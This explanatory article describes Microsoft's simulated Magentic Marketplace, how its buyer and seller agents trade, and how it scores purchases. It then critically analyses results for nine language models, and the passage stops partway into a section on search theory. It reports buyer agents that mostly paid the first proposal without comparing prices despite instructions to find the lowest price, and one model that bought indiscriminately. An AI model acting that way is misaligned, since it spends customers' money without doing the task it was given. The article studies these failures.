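# Simulated marketplaces of AI agents and the biases of AI buyers

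## How Microsoft's simulated marketplace works

Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market that Microsoft released as open-source software in late 2025. AI agents that shopped for customers in it made nearly the best possible purchases when the market gave them the best-matching businesses, and worse ones when they had to search for themselves. They also mostly paid for the first offer they received, without waiting for a better one.

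*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reported both results. How much they matter depends on what the simulated shoppers could see and do, and on how the researchers scored a purchase.

### Agents on both sides of a market

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. An agent is a language model connected to tools. Software gives the model a task and a list of possible actions, such as searching the web, sending an e-mail or making a payment. The model writes out the action it selects, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats. A buyer agent searches, asks questions and pays on a customer's behalf. A seller agent answers questions and makes offers for a business. Microsoft's researchers call the buyer agent an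 "Assistant agent" and the seller agent a "Service agent".

A two-sided market brings together two groups that need each other. Amazon connects shoppers with merchants, and OpenTable connects diners with restaurants. When more restaurants join a booking site, diners get more choice and more competitive prices, and when more diners use it, restaurants have more reason to join. The company in the middle is useful partly because it standardizes how the two sides deal with each other. Merchants list goods in a fixed format, and shoppers use one search box. The arrangement also has drawbacks for both sides, since the company decides who appears at the top of the results and charges the merchants a fee. In a two-sided agentic market, agents act for both the customers and the businesses.

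*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for such markets. Ten Microsoft researchers wrote the paper, and eight of them also worked on Magentic Marketplace. The argument starts from the effort it takes to explain oneself. A woman considering a new tax preparer would have to describe her finances all over again, and may keep her current one for that reason alone. Businesses have tried to reduce this effort with online forms and telephone menus, but these often just move the work to the customer and leave little room for unusual requests.

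Rothschild and colleagues argue that the agents on sale in early 2025 did not solve this because each worked on only one side of the transaction. Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie answered customers' questions in ordinary language, but customers still had to go to each company's assistant themselves. General-purpose agents from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft worked on the customer's side, pointing and clicking on web pages as a person would. These agents can learn only what a page shows, so, like a human visitor, they learn little from the site of a caterer who provides only a contact form and settles every menu by telephone. Businesses that depend on advertising also have reason to block agents that do not look at advertisements.

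When a customer and a business each have an AI agent, the agents can talk to each other directly. Bansal and colleagues explain the economic benefit in terms of information. A business may not list every version of its product online, and a customer can find out about the unlisted ones only through communication that takes time and effort, such as a phone call. This is an information asymmetry, since the seller knows facts about the product that the buyer doesn't, and the buyer has a budget and preferences that the seller cannot see. Two agents can go through the same questions with little effort, and the buyer's agent can repeat them with other businesses. Easier communication should reduce the asymmetry on both sides, so that the customer finds a better match or a lower price and changes supplier more readily.

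Rothschild and colleagues argue that if agents can find each other and bargain freely, a company that mainly standardises communication loses much of its power, although it may still earn money by vetting sellers, settling disputes or selling insurance. They distinguish unscripted communication, in which agents can discuss anything in ordinary language, from unrestricted communication, in which an agent may deal with any other agent. The first depends on technology and the second on market power. A firm with many users could give away a capable buyer agent and let it talk only to approved sellers, as an app store admits only approved apps. They call this an "agentic walled garden" and contrast it with an open "web of agents" that nobody owns. They grant that a walled garden can screen out fraudulent sellers and compensate customers for an agent's mistakes, among other advantages, and that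 an open web would need wide agreement on standards as well as working methods of discovery, trust and security. Their list of firms well placed to build walled gardens includes Microsoft, through its Copilot assistant. In an interview for Microsoft's *Opening digital markets so AI can shop — and negotiate — for you*, Rothschild was blunter than the paper, saying that without an early debate he expects momentum to carry the industry into walled gardens, with less welfare and opportunity for society.

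*The Agentic Economy* makes its argument without an experiment. Its weak point is that easier communication helps a customer only if the buyer agent asks the right questions, puts them to more than one business, and compares the answers before it pays. Rothschild and colleagues largely take this for granted. They expect attention to be less scarce once assistants can deal with millions of businesses, so that competition will shift from catching the customer's eye to earning good feedback. Magentic Marketplace is a tool for testing whether current language models question and compare businesses in this way.

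### The server, its endpoints and the five actions

Gagan Bansal explained in his Microsoft Research Forum talk on *Magentic Marketplace* that markets suit this research because every agent has different information and competing incentives. Earlier studies had mostly looked at one agent doing a task or two agents negotiating a single deal. Bansal and his colleagues wanted to study the whole purchasing process, with hundreds of agents active at once.

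Microsoft built the marketplace like an ordinary website. Each buyer or seller agent is a separate program that sends requests to a central server, in the same format that web browsers and commercial platforms such as Shopify and eBay use. Agents never contact each other directly. The server keeps the catalogue of businesses, runs searches, passes on messages and handles the simulated money. According to Microsoft's *Overview* of the software, it also records every action in a database, so researchers can later read any conversation in full.

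The server accepts requests at three addresses, called endpoints. An agent joins the market through the first, "register", by giving its name and a description of its service. It receives a token, a kind of password that it attaches to every later request. The second endpoint, "protocol", returns a list of the actions the market currently allows and the form each must take. Agents carry out those actions through the third, "action", which handles nearly all the traffic. Keeping the list separate lets researchers add actions, such as refunds or customer reviews, that newer agents can use at once while older agents carry on as before. A program that follows fixed rules can also trade alongside a language model, because the server checks only the form of a request, not what produced it.

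Five actions make up the market as Bansal and colleagues ran it.

| Action | What it does | Buyer agent | Seller agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Takes a query and returns a list of businesses with their descriptions | Yes | No |
| Text message | Carries free text to one other agent | Yes | Yes |
| Proposal | Offers listed items, with quantities and prices | No | Yes |
| Payment | Accepts one particular proposal and pays for it | Yes | No |
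| Receive | Fetches messages that have arrived since the last check | Yes | Yes |

A proposal is a structured offer with its own number, and the buyer agent accepts it by sending a payment that refers to that number. Only sellers can make proposals. If the price is too high, the buyer agent can object in a text message, but it cannot make a binding counter-offer and has to wait for a new proposal. Sellers cannot search for customers. Bansal and colleagues chose this arrangement because shoppers usually make the first move, and they mention seller agents that search for customers as a possible extension.

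According to Microsoft's *Agents*, a page of the software's documentation, the buyer agent works in steps, and the language model selects the next action at each step. The seller agent checks for messages, answers any it finds, and otherwise waits for a set interval before checking again. Microsoft's *run* page lists a default limit of 100 steps for each buyer agent, after which the software stops it.

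Microsoft required that any buyer agent be able to message any seller agent, so that the marketplace would not be a walled garden. But a single server determines which businesses a search returns and carries every message and payment. This makes the marketplace closer to a well-run open platform than to the ownerless web that Rothschild and colleagues hope for. The quality of the server's search function also turns out to matter a great deal.

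### One order, from request to payment

The researchers give the example of a customer named Alice Babel, who asks for a business that offers a Crispy Flautas Plate (rolled, fried tortillas) and has both outdoor seating and live music. Her purchase would go as follows.

Alice's buyer agent starts with a description of what she needs and an instruction to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price. It also gets the total average price of the items on her list, which helps it tell a cheap offer from an expensive one. It does not have a list of restaurants, their menus or their prices.

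The buyer agent begins with a search. In the more realistic version of the experiment, the language model writes the query and the server runs a lexical (keyword) search, whose results may include many businesses that do not suit the customer. The results come in pages of ten. The businesses shown to the buyer agent form its consideration set, from which it can choose whom to contact. In the other version, called perfect search, the buyer agent writes no query, and the server gives it the three best-matching businesses at the start.

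Either way, the buyer agent receives a set of business names with the descriptions that the businesses gave when they registered. These read like advertising. The description of a sample restaurant, Casa Sabor Mexicano, promises vibrant flavours, creative cocktails and a lively space. The restaurant has live music but no parking. Those details are in a separate record, along with the menu and prices, that only the seller agent can access, so a buyer agent has to ask for them. The marketplace is designed this way to reproduce the information gap that the theory is about.

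The buyer agent writes to one or more restaurants. Each seller agent finds the message at its next check, looks at its own menu and list of amenities, and replies. It may answer a question about the seating or immediately propose a sale, such as one Crispy Flautas Plate at a set price. The buyer agent has to fetch the reply before it can use it. According to Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol* page, in a normal order the buyer agent then accepts the proposal and sends the payment, and the seller agent confirms the payment, which ends the conversation.

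In the last stage, proposals arrive one at a time as each seller agent answers, and none of the five actions gathers all the offers and opens them together. A buyer agent holding one proposal has to choose between paying now and checking again later. This choice can introduce first-proposal bias, the tendency to accept the proposal that arrives first whatever comes later. A purchase can also go through even if it fails to meet the customer's needs. If Alice's agent pays a restaurant that has no outdoor seating, the money moves and the order counts as complete, and the mistake appears only in the score.

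### Invented customers, restaurants and contractors

Bansal and colleagues used only synthetic data, so Alice and Casa Sabor Mexicano are both invented. The businesses are Mexican restaurants and home improvement contractors. Each restaurant has a menu, prices, a description, and amenities such as delivery or outdoor seating. Contractors list services instead of dishes, and have attributes such as multilingual staff or background-checked crews. Because the data is synthetic, the researchers can calculate the best possible purchase for every customer and compare it with what the agent bought. They could not do this for real diners whose tastes nobody has recorded.

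The researchers build the marketplace in three stages. They start with a list of items for the trade, each with an average price and a standard deviation, which measures how much the item's price varies between businesses. They divide the list into desirable items, which customers may ask for, and distractors, which only fill up menus.

Next the researchers create the customers. Each wants one to three of the desirable items and one or two amenities, and has target prices drawn from the same price distributions. A language model turns these details into a request in plain English. No customer's order may be contained in another's. For example, if one customer wants only flautas, no other customer may want flautas and a salad, because a business set up for the second would also serve the first.

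The researchers create the businesses last, building each one around a particular customer. They add distractors to that customer's items to make a menu, and draw each item's price independently. They then assign amenities so that only some of the candidate businesses have everything the customer requires. A language model writes each business's name and description.

The marketplace comes in two sizes, small (33 customers and 99 businesses) and medium (100 customers and 300 businesses), both with three businesses per customer. With this ratio and the rule about overlapping orders, about three of the 300 businesses in the medium market carry everything a given customer wants, and fewer than three also have the right amenities. A buyer agent that picked a business at random would almost always fail. Perfect search helps so much because three names are enough to cover every business with a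 matching menu, which leaves the agent only to ask about amenities and compare prices.

The researchers draw prices independently, so a more expensive restaurant in this market is not a better one. Flautas that sell for $13 are the same as flautas that sell for $9. Real shoppers often treat a low price as a warning, sometimes rightly, but buyer agents here don't need to make that judgement, which is one of the harder ones in ordinary shopping. An agent that passes over a cheaper offer meeting every requirement has clearly made a mistake, which makes mistakes easy to count.

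### How the researchers score a purchase

Every completed purchase gets a score in dollars, its utility to the customer:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity that the customer required, and 0 if anything is missing. There is nothing in between. Price is what the buyer agent paid. Value is what it is worth to the customer, in dollars, to have the whole need met, and Bansal and colleagues set it at twice the average price of the desired items. They chose the factor of two so that a customer who pays exactly the average price gains as much as the restaurant takes in. (That equality holds only if "average price" means the total for the order, and not the average per dish, so this is how the formula has to be read.)

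Take a customer whose items together cost $20 on average. The value of a successful purchase is then $40.

| What the buyer agent does | Value × fit | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys an order that meets every requirement, at $18 | $40 | $18 | +$22 |
| Buys a cheaper order that lacks one amenity, at $15 | $0 | $15 | −$15 |
| Buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The cheaper order is the worst of the three outcomes, worse than placing no order. The researchers compare whole markets by consumer welfare, the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases, so a few bad orders can cancel the gains from several good ones.

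The formula rewards meeting the customer's requirements much more than finding a low price. If buyer agents pay about the average price, the expected utility of a purchase is aPf − P, or P(af − 1), where P is the average price of an order, a is the factor that sets the value (here 2), and f is the share of purchases that meet every requirement. With a equal to 2, this is zero when f is one half, so a buyer agent that meets every requirement in half of its purchases brings its customers no net benefit. One that does so in three quarters of its purchases achieves only half the utility of a flawless record at the same prices. On the $20 order, a ten per cent discount adds $2 to the score, while overlooking a missing patio loses the whole $40 of value, as much as twenty such discounts.

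The break-even point also depends on a number the researchers chose. If they had set the value of a correct purchase at three times the average price, a buyer agent would break even with one correct purchase in three, and careless agents would score much better. The models' ranking might well stay the same, but the gaps between them would change, whether measured in dollars or as a share of the best possible result. Such a percentage is therefore not a reliable measure of what a real customer would lose.

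Most real customers would also find the all-or-nothing rule too harsh. Someone who gets the right dinner at a good price, but without live music, still gets most of what they wanted. If the missing amenity reduced the order's value by a quarter, the $15 order in the example would score $30 − $15 = $15, making it a respectable second best. The rule fits some requirements well (a wheelchair user who cannot get into the restaurant gains nothing) and others poorly, but it gives them all the same weight. It also leaves out the quality of the food or workmanship, the customer's waiting time, and the distance to the business. And since consumer welfare counts only the customers' side, any overpayment lowers the total even though a seller receives the money.

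The scoring rule is defensible because the researchers told each buyer agent to find a business that satisfied all the requirements. An agent that bought a dinner without the requested music had therefore failed at its task, however pleasant the dinner. The score is a reasonable test of whether agents do what their customers ask, but a crude estimate of human satisfaction. Microsoft acknowledges this in its *Magentic Marketplace* blog post, which describes the set-up as a starting point "not intended to be definitive" and invites other researchers to add richer requests and measures.

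Agents also do not learn from earlier purchases, sellers gain no reputation, and a customer whose agent paid for the wrong thing cannot return it or warn others. Bansal and colleagues name the market's static design as a limitation of their experiments. Careless buyers and dishonest sellers do not face the pressures that discipline them in ordinary commerce, but dishonest sellers also cannot learn by trial and error what works.

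### The models behind the agents

The results cover nine language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20b from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic; Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google; and Qwen3-14b and the smaller Qwen3-4b-2507 from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-OSS-20b and the Qwen models are open, so anyone can download and run them; the others are available only through their makers. Not every model took part in every experiment. In the tests that varied the number of search results, the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its figures there do not show how it would perform with more reasoning.

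The researchers ran each experiment five times and reported the average and the spread. Five runs give a fair idea of how much the results vary by chance with the same agents, but they cannot show whether the results would hold for flights, insurance or second-hand cars.

All the agents used a simple design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The software did not require a buyer agent to collect a minimum number of offers or fill in a comparison table before it paid. The results therefore describe language models running in a simple loop, and a company selling a shopping agent could apply stricter rules to the same model. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-4o from 2024, so the results show how that generation of models shopped.

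## How well buyer agents bought with realistic and with perfect search

A consumer welfare total of $1,800 for a hundred customers is hard to judge on its own, so Bansal and colleagues compared the agents' results with the welfare that four simple shopping rules would have produced for the same customers. They did this for restaurants and contractors in the medium-sized market.

### Four shopping rules for comparison

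The four rules, which the researchers call baselines, don't use a language model. Each rule starts with the businesses whose menus include everything the customer wants, about three per customer, so no search is needed. The rules differ in the information they use to choose among these businesses.

One shopper knows only the menus and picks a business at random. Another also knows the prices and picks the cheapest, without knowing which businesses have the required amenities. A third knows the menus and amenities but not the prices, and picks at random among the businesses that meet every requirement. The optimal shopper knows everything and picks the cheapest business that meets every requirement.

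An invented example shows how much these shoppers' results differ. Suppose a customer's order costs $20 on average, so a correct order is worth $40 to the customer. Three restaurants offer the dishes, at $17, $19 and $24. One of them lacks the patio the customer asked for, and each is equally likely to be the one.

| Shopper knows | Shopper picks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Menus | At random | $6.67 |
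| Menus and prices | The cheapest | $9.67 |
| Menus and amenities | At random among those that qualify | $20.00 |
| Menus, prices and amenities | The cheapest that qualifies | $22.33 |

Knowing the prices adds $3 to the random shopper's score, and knowing the amenities adds more than $13. Under the scoring rule, a dinner loses its whole $40 of value when the patio is missing, and in this example a low price doesn't indicate whether a restaurant has one. The shopper who buys the cheapest dinner therefore picks a restaurant without a patio one time in three, as often as the random shopper does, and saves only a few dollars each time. If two of the three restaurants lacked a patio, both shoppers would lose money on average.

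The last two shoppers in the table also have similar scores. Someone who checks every requirement but ignores prices gets about 90 per cent of the optimum in this example. If only one restaurant qualifies, the two scores are identical, because there are no other prices to compare. A buyer agent can therefore come close to the optimum in this market without comparing prices.

### What the agents achieved

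Only about three businesses in the whole market carry a given customer's full order, so with lexical search, about seven or more of the ten businesses on any page will be unsuitable. The buyer agent has to ask the businesses to find out which ones are suitable.

With perfect search, the buyer agent starts with the same businesses that the four imaginary shoppers choose from, so its score can be compared with theirs. An agent that asked no questions and paid one of the three businesses at random would score about the same as the random shopper. An agent that checked amenities but ignored prices would score about the same as the shopper who knows only menus and amenities.

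All six proprietary models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) beat the random shopper and the cheapest-price shopper even with lexical search, though the agents had to find the matching menus themselves, which neither of those shoppers had to do. A buyer can't reliably beat the cheapest-price shopper without learning about amenities, and the agents could learn about them only by asking the seller agents. So the conversations between agents helped customers, as Rothschild and colleagues had predicted.

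Scores rose with perfect search. Bansal and colleagues single out GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they say came very close to the optimum and beat the shopper who knows the amenities but not the prices.

Bansal and colleagues present these results in a chart and in words, without a table of values. The best available figures come from a related experiment in the restaurant market, in which they varied the number of results that lexical search returned. In Microsoft's blog post, they give approximate totals for searches that returned three results, the fewest they tried. The optimum was about $2,200, or $22 per customer.

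| Model | Consumer welfare, 100 customers | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | $2,000 | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | 70% |

With lexical search, every model's welfare fell below these totals as the lists grew longer. If a correct order is worth about $40 to each customer, which fits an optimum of $22 per customer, GPT-4o's shortfall of $650 would correspond to about 16 customers in a hundred getting an order that failed a requirement, or about 30 getting no order. For GPT-5, the figures would be about 5 and 9. The totals alone don't show which kind of mistake the agents made, but they probably made both.

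The researchers use a box plot to show how much each model's five runs varied, but they give no figures for the spread in the text and no statistical test of the differences between models. The order of models that finished close together may therefore not reflect a real difference. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger.

The comparison also includes no human shoppers or agents that read ordinary web pages. A person who called the three restaurants and asked about the patio would do at least as well as the shopper who knows only menus and amenities. Bansal and colleagues conclude that two-sided agentic markets can achieve reasonable welfare by reducing information asymmetries. Their results support that conclusion but don't show that customers would be better off than they are with today's websites and telephones.

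### Which models came close to the optimum

Microsoft's researchers have described the same experiment in three places, and they name different models each time.

| Account | Near the optimum with perfect search | Near the optimum with lexical search |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None named |
| Blog post | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
| Talk | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 | None named |

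Only GPT-4.1 appears in both the paper and the blog post. Gagan Bansal left it out of his talk, although he may have meant the two models he named only as examples. The paper's revision does not explain the difference, because a version dated a week earlier used the same wording. The blog post followed on 5 November 2025, five days after the revised paper.

This may be partly because the blog post covers only the restaurant market, while the paper also covers contractors. The Claude results may also have come late, since both the paper and the blog post report them but neither includes a Claude model in its list of models under test. The sentence about GPT-4.1 and Gemini could be left over from an earlier draft, but that would not explain why it omits GPT-5, which was on the list.

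The order of the models in the chart favours the blog post's version, but it is not reliable enough to settle the matter. According to the paper's caption, the researchers sorted the models by their welfare with perfect search. The blog post's description of its restaurant chart lists the two Claude models first, followed by GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and then Gemini. But the same list puts GPT-4o ahead of the open model GPT-OSS-20b, while both written accounts have GPT-OSS-20b doing better than GPT-4o with perfect search. The accounts do support the conclusion that several leading models of 2025 came near the optimum when they started with the right businesses, and that GPT-4.1 was probably one of them.

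The disagreement about lexical search matters more. Bansal and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that leading models can approach the optimum "but only under ideal search conditions", whereas in the blog post they write that GPT-5 came near it under realistic conditions. GPT-5 reached 91 per cent of the optimum with three lexical results and minimal reasoning, which makes the blog post's claim plausible if a nine per cent shortfall counts as near. The "only" in the abstract looks too strong for GPT-5, although it may well hold for the other models.

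The software and data are public, so a rerun could settle these points. Nobody appears to have published one with models released in 2026, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall newer models have removed.

### The weaker open models

The open models varied more than the proprietary ones. GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, beat the proprietary GPT-4o in the restaurant market with both kinds of search. The even smaller Qwen3-4b-2507 came close to GPT-4o in the contractor market. Its results were competitive when search was perfect but fell sharply with lexical search, where most businesses on a page did not suit the customer.

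Bansal and colleagues report that open models in general did notably worse with lexical search than with perfect search, though their blog post describes GPT-OSS-20b as strong under both. Either way, good and bad buyers did not divide neatly into proprietary and open models.

Qwen3-14b did badly with both kinds of search. The researchers read through seven of its trials by hand and found three kinds of failure:

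- **Stopping before payment.** The agent ended its work without paying for anything, so the customer got no order and the score was zero.
- **Role confusion.** The agent criticised its own mistaken action and carried it out at the same time.
- **Indiscriminate buying.** The agent made too many purchases, with no apparent basis for choosing between them.

Under the scoring rule, an agent that stops early costs its customer nothing, while one that buys repeatedly pays the full price each time. As written, though, the formula also counts the full value of every correct order, so a second dinner with a patio adds as much as the first, even though a real customer would value it less. Buying from every seller would lower the score only if fewer than about half of the orders met the requirements.

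Bansal and colleagues attribute Qwen3-14b's results mainly to limited reasoning ability. They accept that their instructions may have suited the model badly, but argue that better instructions would not have solved the problem. Seven trials are weak evidence for that. To fit long shopping conversations, the researchers also raised the amount of text the model could take in at once to about four times its normal limit, and they report no test of whether this hurt its performance. Size alone cannot explain the results, since the smaller but more recent Qwen3-4b-2507 did complete its purchases.

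### Finding sellers, questioning them and deciding

A buyer agent can lose money for its customer by failing to find the right businesses, failing to ask them the right questions, or choosing badly among the offers it gets. Bansal and colleagues designed their comparisons to show which of these problems limits buyer agents most, and the comparisons were most successful at isolating the first.

Perfect search removes the task of finding sellers and changes nothing else, so the rise in welfare from lexical to perfect search measures how much welfare is lost to poor search. Claude Sonnet 4 came near the optimum with perfect search, according to the blog post. With three lexical results it fell about $4 per customer short of the optimum, which gives a rough idea of the size of the loss. Some of that $4 may reflect mistakes by the agent that poor results only made more likely, since an agent with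 a list of mostly unsuitable restaurants holds more useless conversations and has more chances to accept a bad offer. Better search would prevent those mistakes too, so a company running such a market could help its customers considerably without changing the agents.

Perfect search is more realistic than it sounds. The server in the experiment had each customer's order as a structured list and could match it exactly against the menus, while a real search engine would have to work from a sentence in plain English. But many booking sites already store menus and amenities in searchable form, and including those details in the search results would spare the buyer agent many of its questions.

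The shortfall that remains with perfect search is harder to interpret, because it reflects both how buyer agents question sellers and how they decide. If a buyer agent pays a restaurant that lacks the patio its customer wanted, the score is the same whether the agent never asked about a patio, learned there was none and paid anyway, or was given a wrong answer by the seller agent, which is usually a language model too.

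The researchers could have separated them by giving the buyer agent the complete menus, prices and amenities of the three businesses, because any remaining loss would then have come from the decision alone. None of the paper's conditions does this. The researchers could also have used the stored messages to count how often the agents asked about each required amenity, but they report no such count.

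*PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, makes the related criticism that earlier tests of shopping agents, including Magentic Marketplace, do not isolate which option an agent prefers when several would satisfy the customer. *PriceBench* treats a model's preferences as identifiable only if the model passes a check for sensitivity to the order of the options, because an agent that always takes the first option reveals nothing about which hotels it prefers. The criticism applies less to Magentic Marketplace's scores. Only price matters between two businesses that both qualify, so the correct choice is always clear, even though the reason an agent chose wrongly is not.

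The best evidence that any agents compared prices is that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the shopper who knows the amenities but not the prices. If sellers' reply times are unrelated to their prices, an agent that paid for the first suitable offer would only match that shopper on average. These two models must therefore have found cheaper offers more often than by chance, perhaps by asking about prices before any formal proposal arrived. But the advantage is only a dollar or two on a $20 order, and each model had only five runs, so this is weak evidence that the agents compared prices.

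## Buyer agents and the first offer they receive

Bansal and colleagues tested more directly whether order affects how buyer agents choose between competing offers. In one test they changed a business's position in the search results, and in the other they recorded whether a buyer agent accepted the first, second or third proposal it received. The proprietary models mostly ignored search position, but every model that managed to buy anything strongly favoured the first proposal.

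### The place in the list

Position bias is the tendency to favour a business because of its place in a list of results. Bansal and colleagues tested for it by giving buyer agents three identical businesses and changing only the order in which the search returned them. A buyer without position bias would choose the business in each position about a third of the time, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that. The small open model Qwen3-4B chose the business listed third 57.1 per cent of the time among restaurants and 66.7 per cent among contractors.

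The paper describes this as more than double the rate of random choice, which is a slight overstatement because 66.7 per cent is exactly double and 57.1 per cent is 1.7 times. In their blog post, Bansal and colleagues also report a strong preference for the last business, but they attribute it to "Qwen2.5-14b-2507", which is not on their list of models. They probably meant Qwen3-4b-2507.

The proprietary models' even choices could come from careful comparison or from always taking the first offer. Bansal and colleagues take them as a sign that these models can weigh all the results together instead of working down the list. But an agent that writes to all three businesses at once and pays whichever answers first would also spread its purchases evenly, without comparing anything, because the sellers are identical and each is about equally likely to answer first.

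### The order of arrival

The paper gives a few rates from the proposal test in its text, and the blog post charts six models in what appears to be a single trade. The chart does not name the trade, but restaurants are more likely, since the post's welfare results are for restaurants. The last column of the table shows how uncertain each first-proposal rate is, based on an assumption, explained below, about the number of purchases.

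| Model | Trade | First proposal | Second | Third | 95% interval for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Probably restaurants | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80–100% |
| Qwen3-4B | Probably restaurants | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably restaurants | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 70–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probably restaurants | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 62–96% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Probably restaurants | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 55–93% |
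| GPT-4.1 | Contractors | 60% | about 27% (the remainder) | 13.3% | 36–80% |
| Qwen3-14b | Probably restaurants | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

According to the paper, Sonnet 4.5 also reached 100 per cent in at least one condition, presumably in the trade that the chart leaves out. GPT-4.1 had the lowest first-proposal rate of any model that made purchases, at 60 per cent. In their talk, Bansal and colleagues gave a range of almost 80 to 100 per cent, which excludes that result. Qwen3-14b scored zero because it generally failed to pay for anything, so the paper's statement that every model tested showed the bias can only refer to the models that completed purchases. The chart has no bars for GPT-5.

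Bansal and colleagues do not report how many purchases they used to calculate each rate. All but one of the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth (6.7 per cent is one in 15, and 93.3 per cent is 14 in 15), so each row probably covers 15 purchases, perhaps three in each of the five runs. Thirty purchases could give the same figures, but some rates would then be likely to be odd multiples of one thirtieth, and none are. The exception, Qwen3-4B's 57.1 per cent in the position test, equals eight out of 14, which would fit a set of 15 trials in which the agent once failed to buy.

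The bias is probably real for every model that bought. Even GPT-4.1, which had the lowest rate at 60 per cent, has an interval of 36 to 80 per cent over 15 purchases, just above the 33 per cent expected by chance. The ranking of the models is much less reliable. GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-4o differ by three purchases, and a rerun could easily reverse them. Only the gap between 60 and 100 per cent is hard to attribute to chance, and since 60 per cent is the lowest of about a dozen figures, it may be low partly by chance. The intervals also treat the 15 purchases as independent. If the five runs repeated the same three orders, and the model tended to repeat its choices, the true uncertainty is larger.

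The same calculation applies to the position test. If a model chose the first business in five of 15 purchases, the confidence interval would be about 15 to 58 per cent, which is too wide to rule out a moderate preference for the top of the list.

### The claim of a ten- to thirtyfold advantage

According to the paper's abstract, first-proposal bias creates "10-30x advantages for response speed over quality". This advantage is the acceptance rate for first proposals divided by the rate for third proposals. It is 14 for Sonnet 4.5, 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12 for GPT-OSS-20b, but only 4.5 for GPT-4.1 with contractors, a figure the paper itself reports. The chart gives no ratio for GPT-4o or Qwen3-4B because neither ever accepted a third proposal, which would mean dividing by zero.

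If each rate rests on 15 purchases, no single row can give a ratio above 14. A figure nearer 30 must come from combining rows or from treating "near zero" as about three per cent. Together, the five models in the chart that made purchases chose the first proposal 69 times out of 75 and the second and third three times each, a ratio of 23 to one. That falls inside the range, but a single purchase can change such ratios substantially. If one of Sonnet 4.5's 14 first-proposal purchases had gone to the third proposal instead, its ratio would have fallen from 14 to 6.5. The safer claim is that about nine in ten purchases went to the first proposal, compared with the one in three expected by chance.

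"Speed over quality" is the more doubtful half of the claim. The rates compare early proposals with late ones. To show that speed beats quality, the researchers would have had to make the later proposals cheaper or better and see whether the agents still passed them over. They report no such trial, and none in which some sellers answered faster by design. The phrase has nonetheless begun to circulate as a finding. *PriceBench*, for example, repeats it almost word for word in its summary of Magentic Marketplace.

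### Whether waiting was possible, and whether it would have paid

Microsoft's software let a buyer agent with only one proposal wait instead of paying for it. Because the score ignores time, looking again would not have left the customer worse off.

It is less clear whether the buyer agent would have gained anything by looking beyond the first proposal. Bansal and colleagues say the three businesses were identical in the position test, but not whether they were in the proposal test. They introduce the two tests together, so they may well have used the same businesses for both. If the proposals were identical, taking the first one did not hurt the customer, only the sellers whose proposals came later. The agent still did not follow its instructions very well, because it had to find the lowest price and could not know in advance that the prices were the same. If the proposals differed, the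 bias hurt customers, but Bansal and colleagues do not compare the proposals that agents accepted with the ones they passed over.

The first-proposal rate also combines different behaviours. An agent may have stopped looking too soon, either by writing to only one business or by writing to all three and paying before the other two replied. Or it may have read all three proposals and chosen the earliest because it came first. The stored messages would show how many proposals each agent had when it paid, but the published accounts don't report this.

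Qwen3-4B favoured the last business in a list, yet in the chart it took the first proposal every time. If it had compared three proposals side by side with the same leaning towards the end, it should have taken the third most often, so it probably paid before the other proposals arrived. Bansal and colleagues seem to interpret the other models' behaviour the same way, since they write that the agents with rates of 100 per cent never waited to compare.

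For the same reason, the word "anchoring", which the paper also uses, doesn't fit well. In psychology, anchoring means that a person's later estimates shift towards the first number they saw. This can happen to traders in a double auction, who see one price and then judge or name another, but an agent that pays for the first proposal makes no later judgement that the first price could distort.

### Satisficing and the reservation price

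Bansal and colleagues use a better word, "satisficing", for what the agents did. Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist, coined the term in the 1950s for setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. Simon did not regard this as a failing. Nobody can examine every house for sale or every possible job, and looking takes time, so a buyer who insists on the best may end up worse off than one who settles for something good enough. People also raise their standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they aren't.

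Economists use search theory to work out how good an offer must be for a buyer to accept it. Suppose a buyer knows how prices vary between sellers but not which seller charges what, and getting each further offer takes time and trouble worth a fixed amount *c*. If the buyer already holds an offer at price *r*, it should ask for another only if the expected saving is greater than *c*. The buyer's reservation price is the value of *r* at which the expected saving equals *c*. The best rule is to accept any offer at or below that price and otherwise keep looking.

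Take prices that are equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $12. The chance that the next offer beats *r* is (r − 8)/4, and when it does, the average saving is (r − 8)/2. Multiplying the two gives the expected saving from one more look:

expected saving = (r − 8)² / 8

Setting this equal to *c* gives a reservation price of 8 + √(8c).

| Cost of one more offer | Reservation price | What the buyer should do |
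|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $12.00 | Take the first offer, whatever its price |
| $0.50 | $10.00 | Take an offer from the cheaper half |
| $0.02 | $8.40 | Take an offer only from the cheapest tenth |
| Nothing | $8.00 | Look at every offer |

The rule also works with only three sellers, as long as earlier offers stay open. If all three offers are above the reservation price, the buyer goes back to the cheapest.

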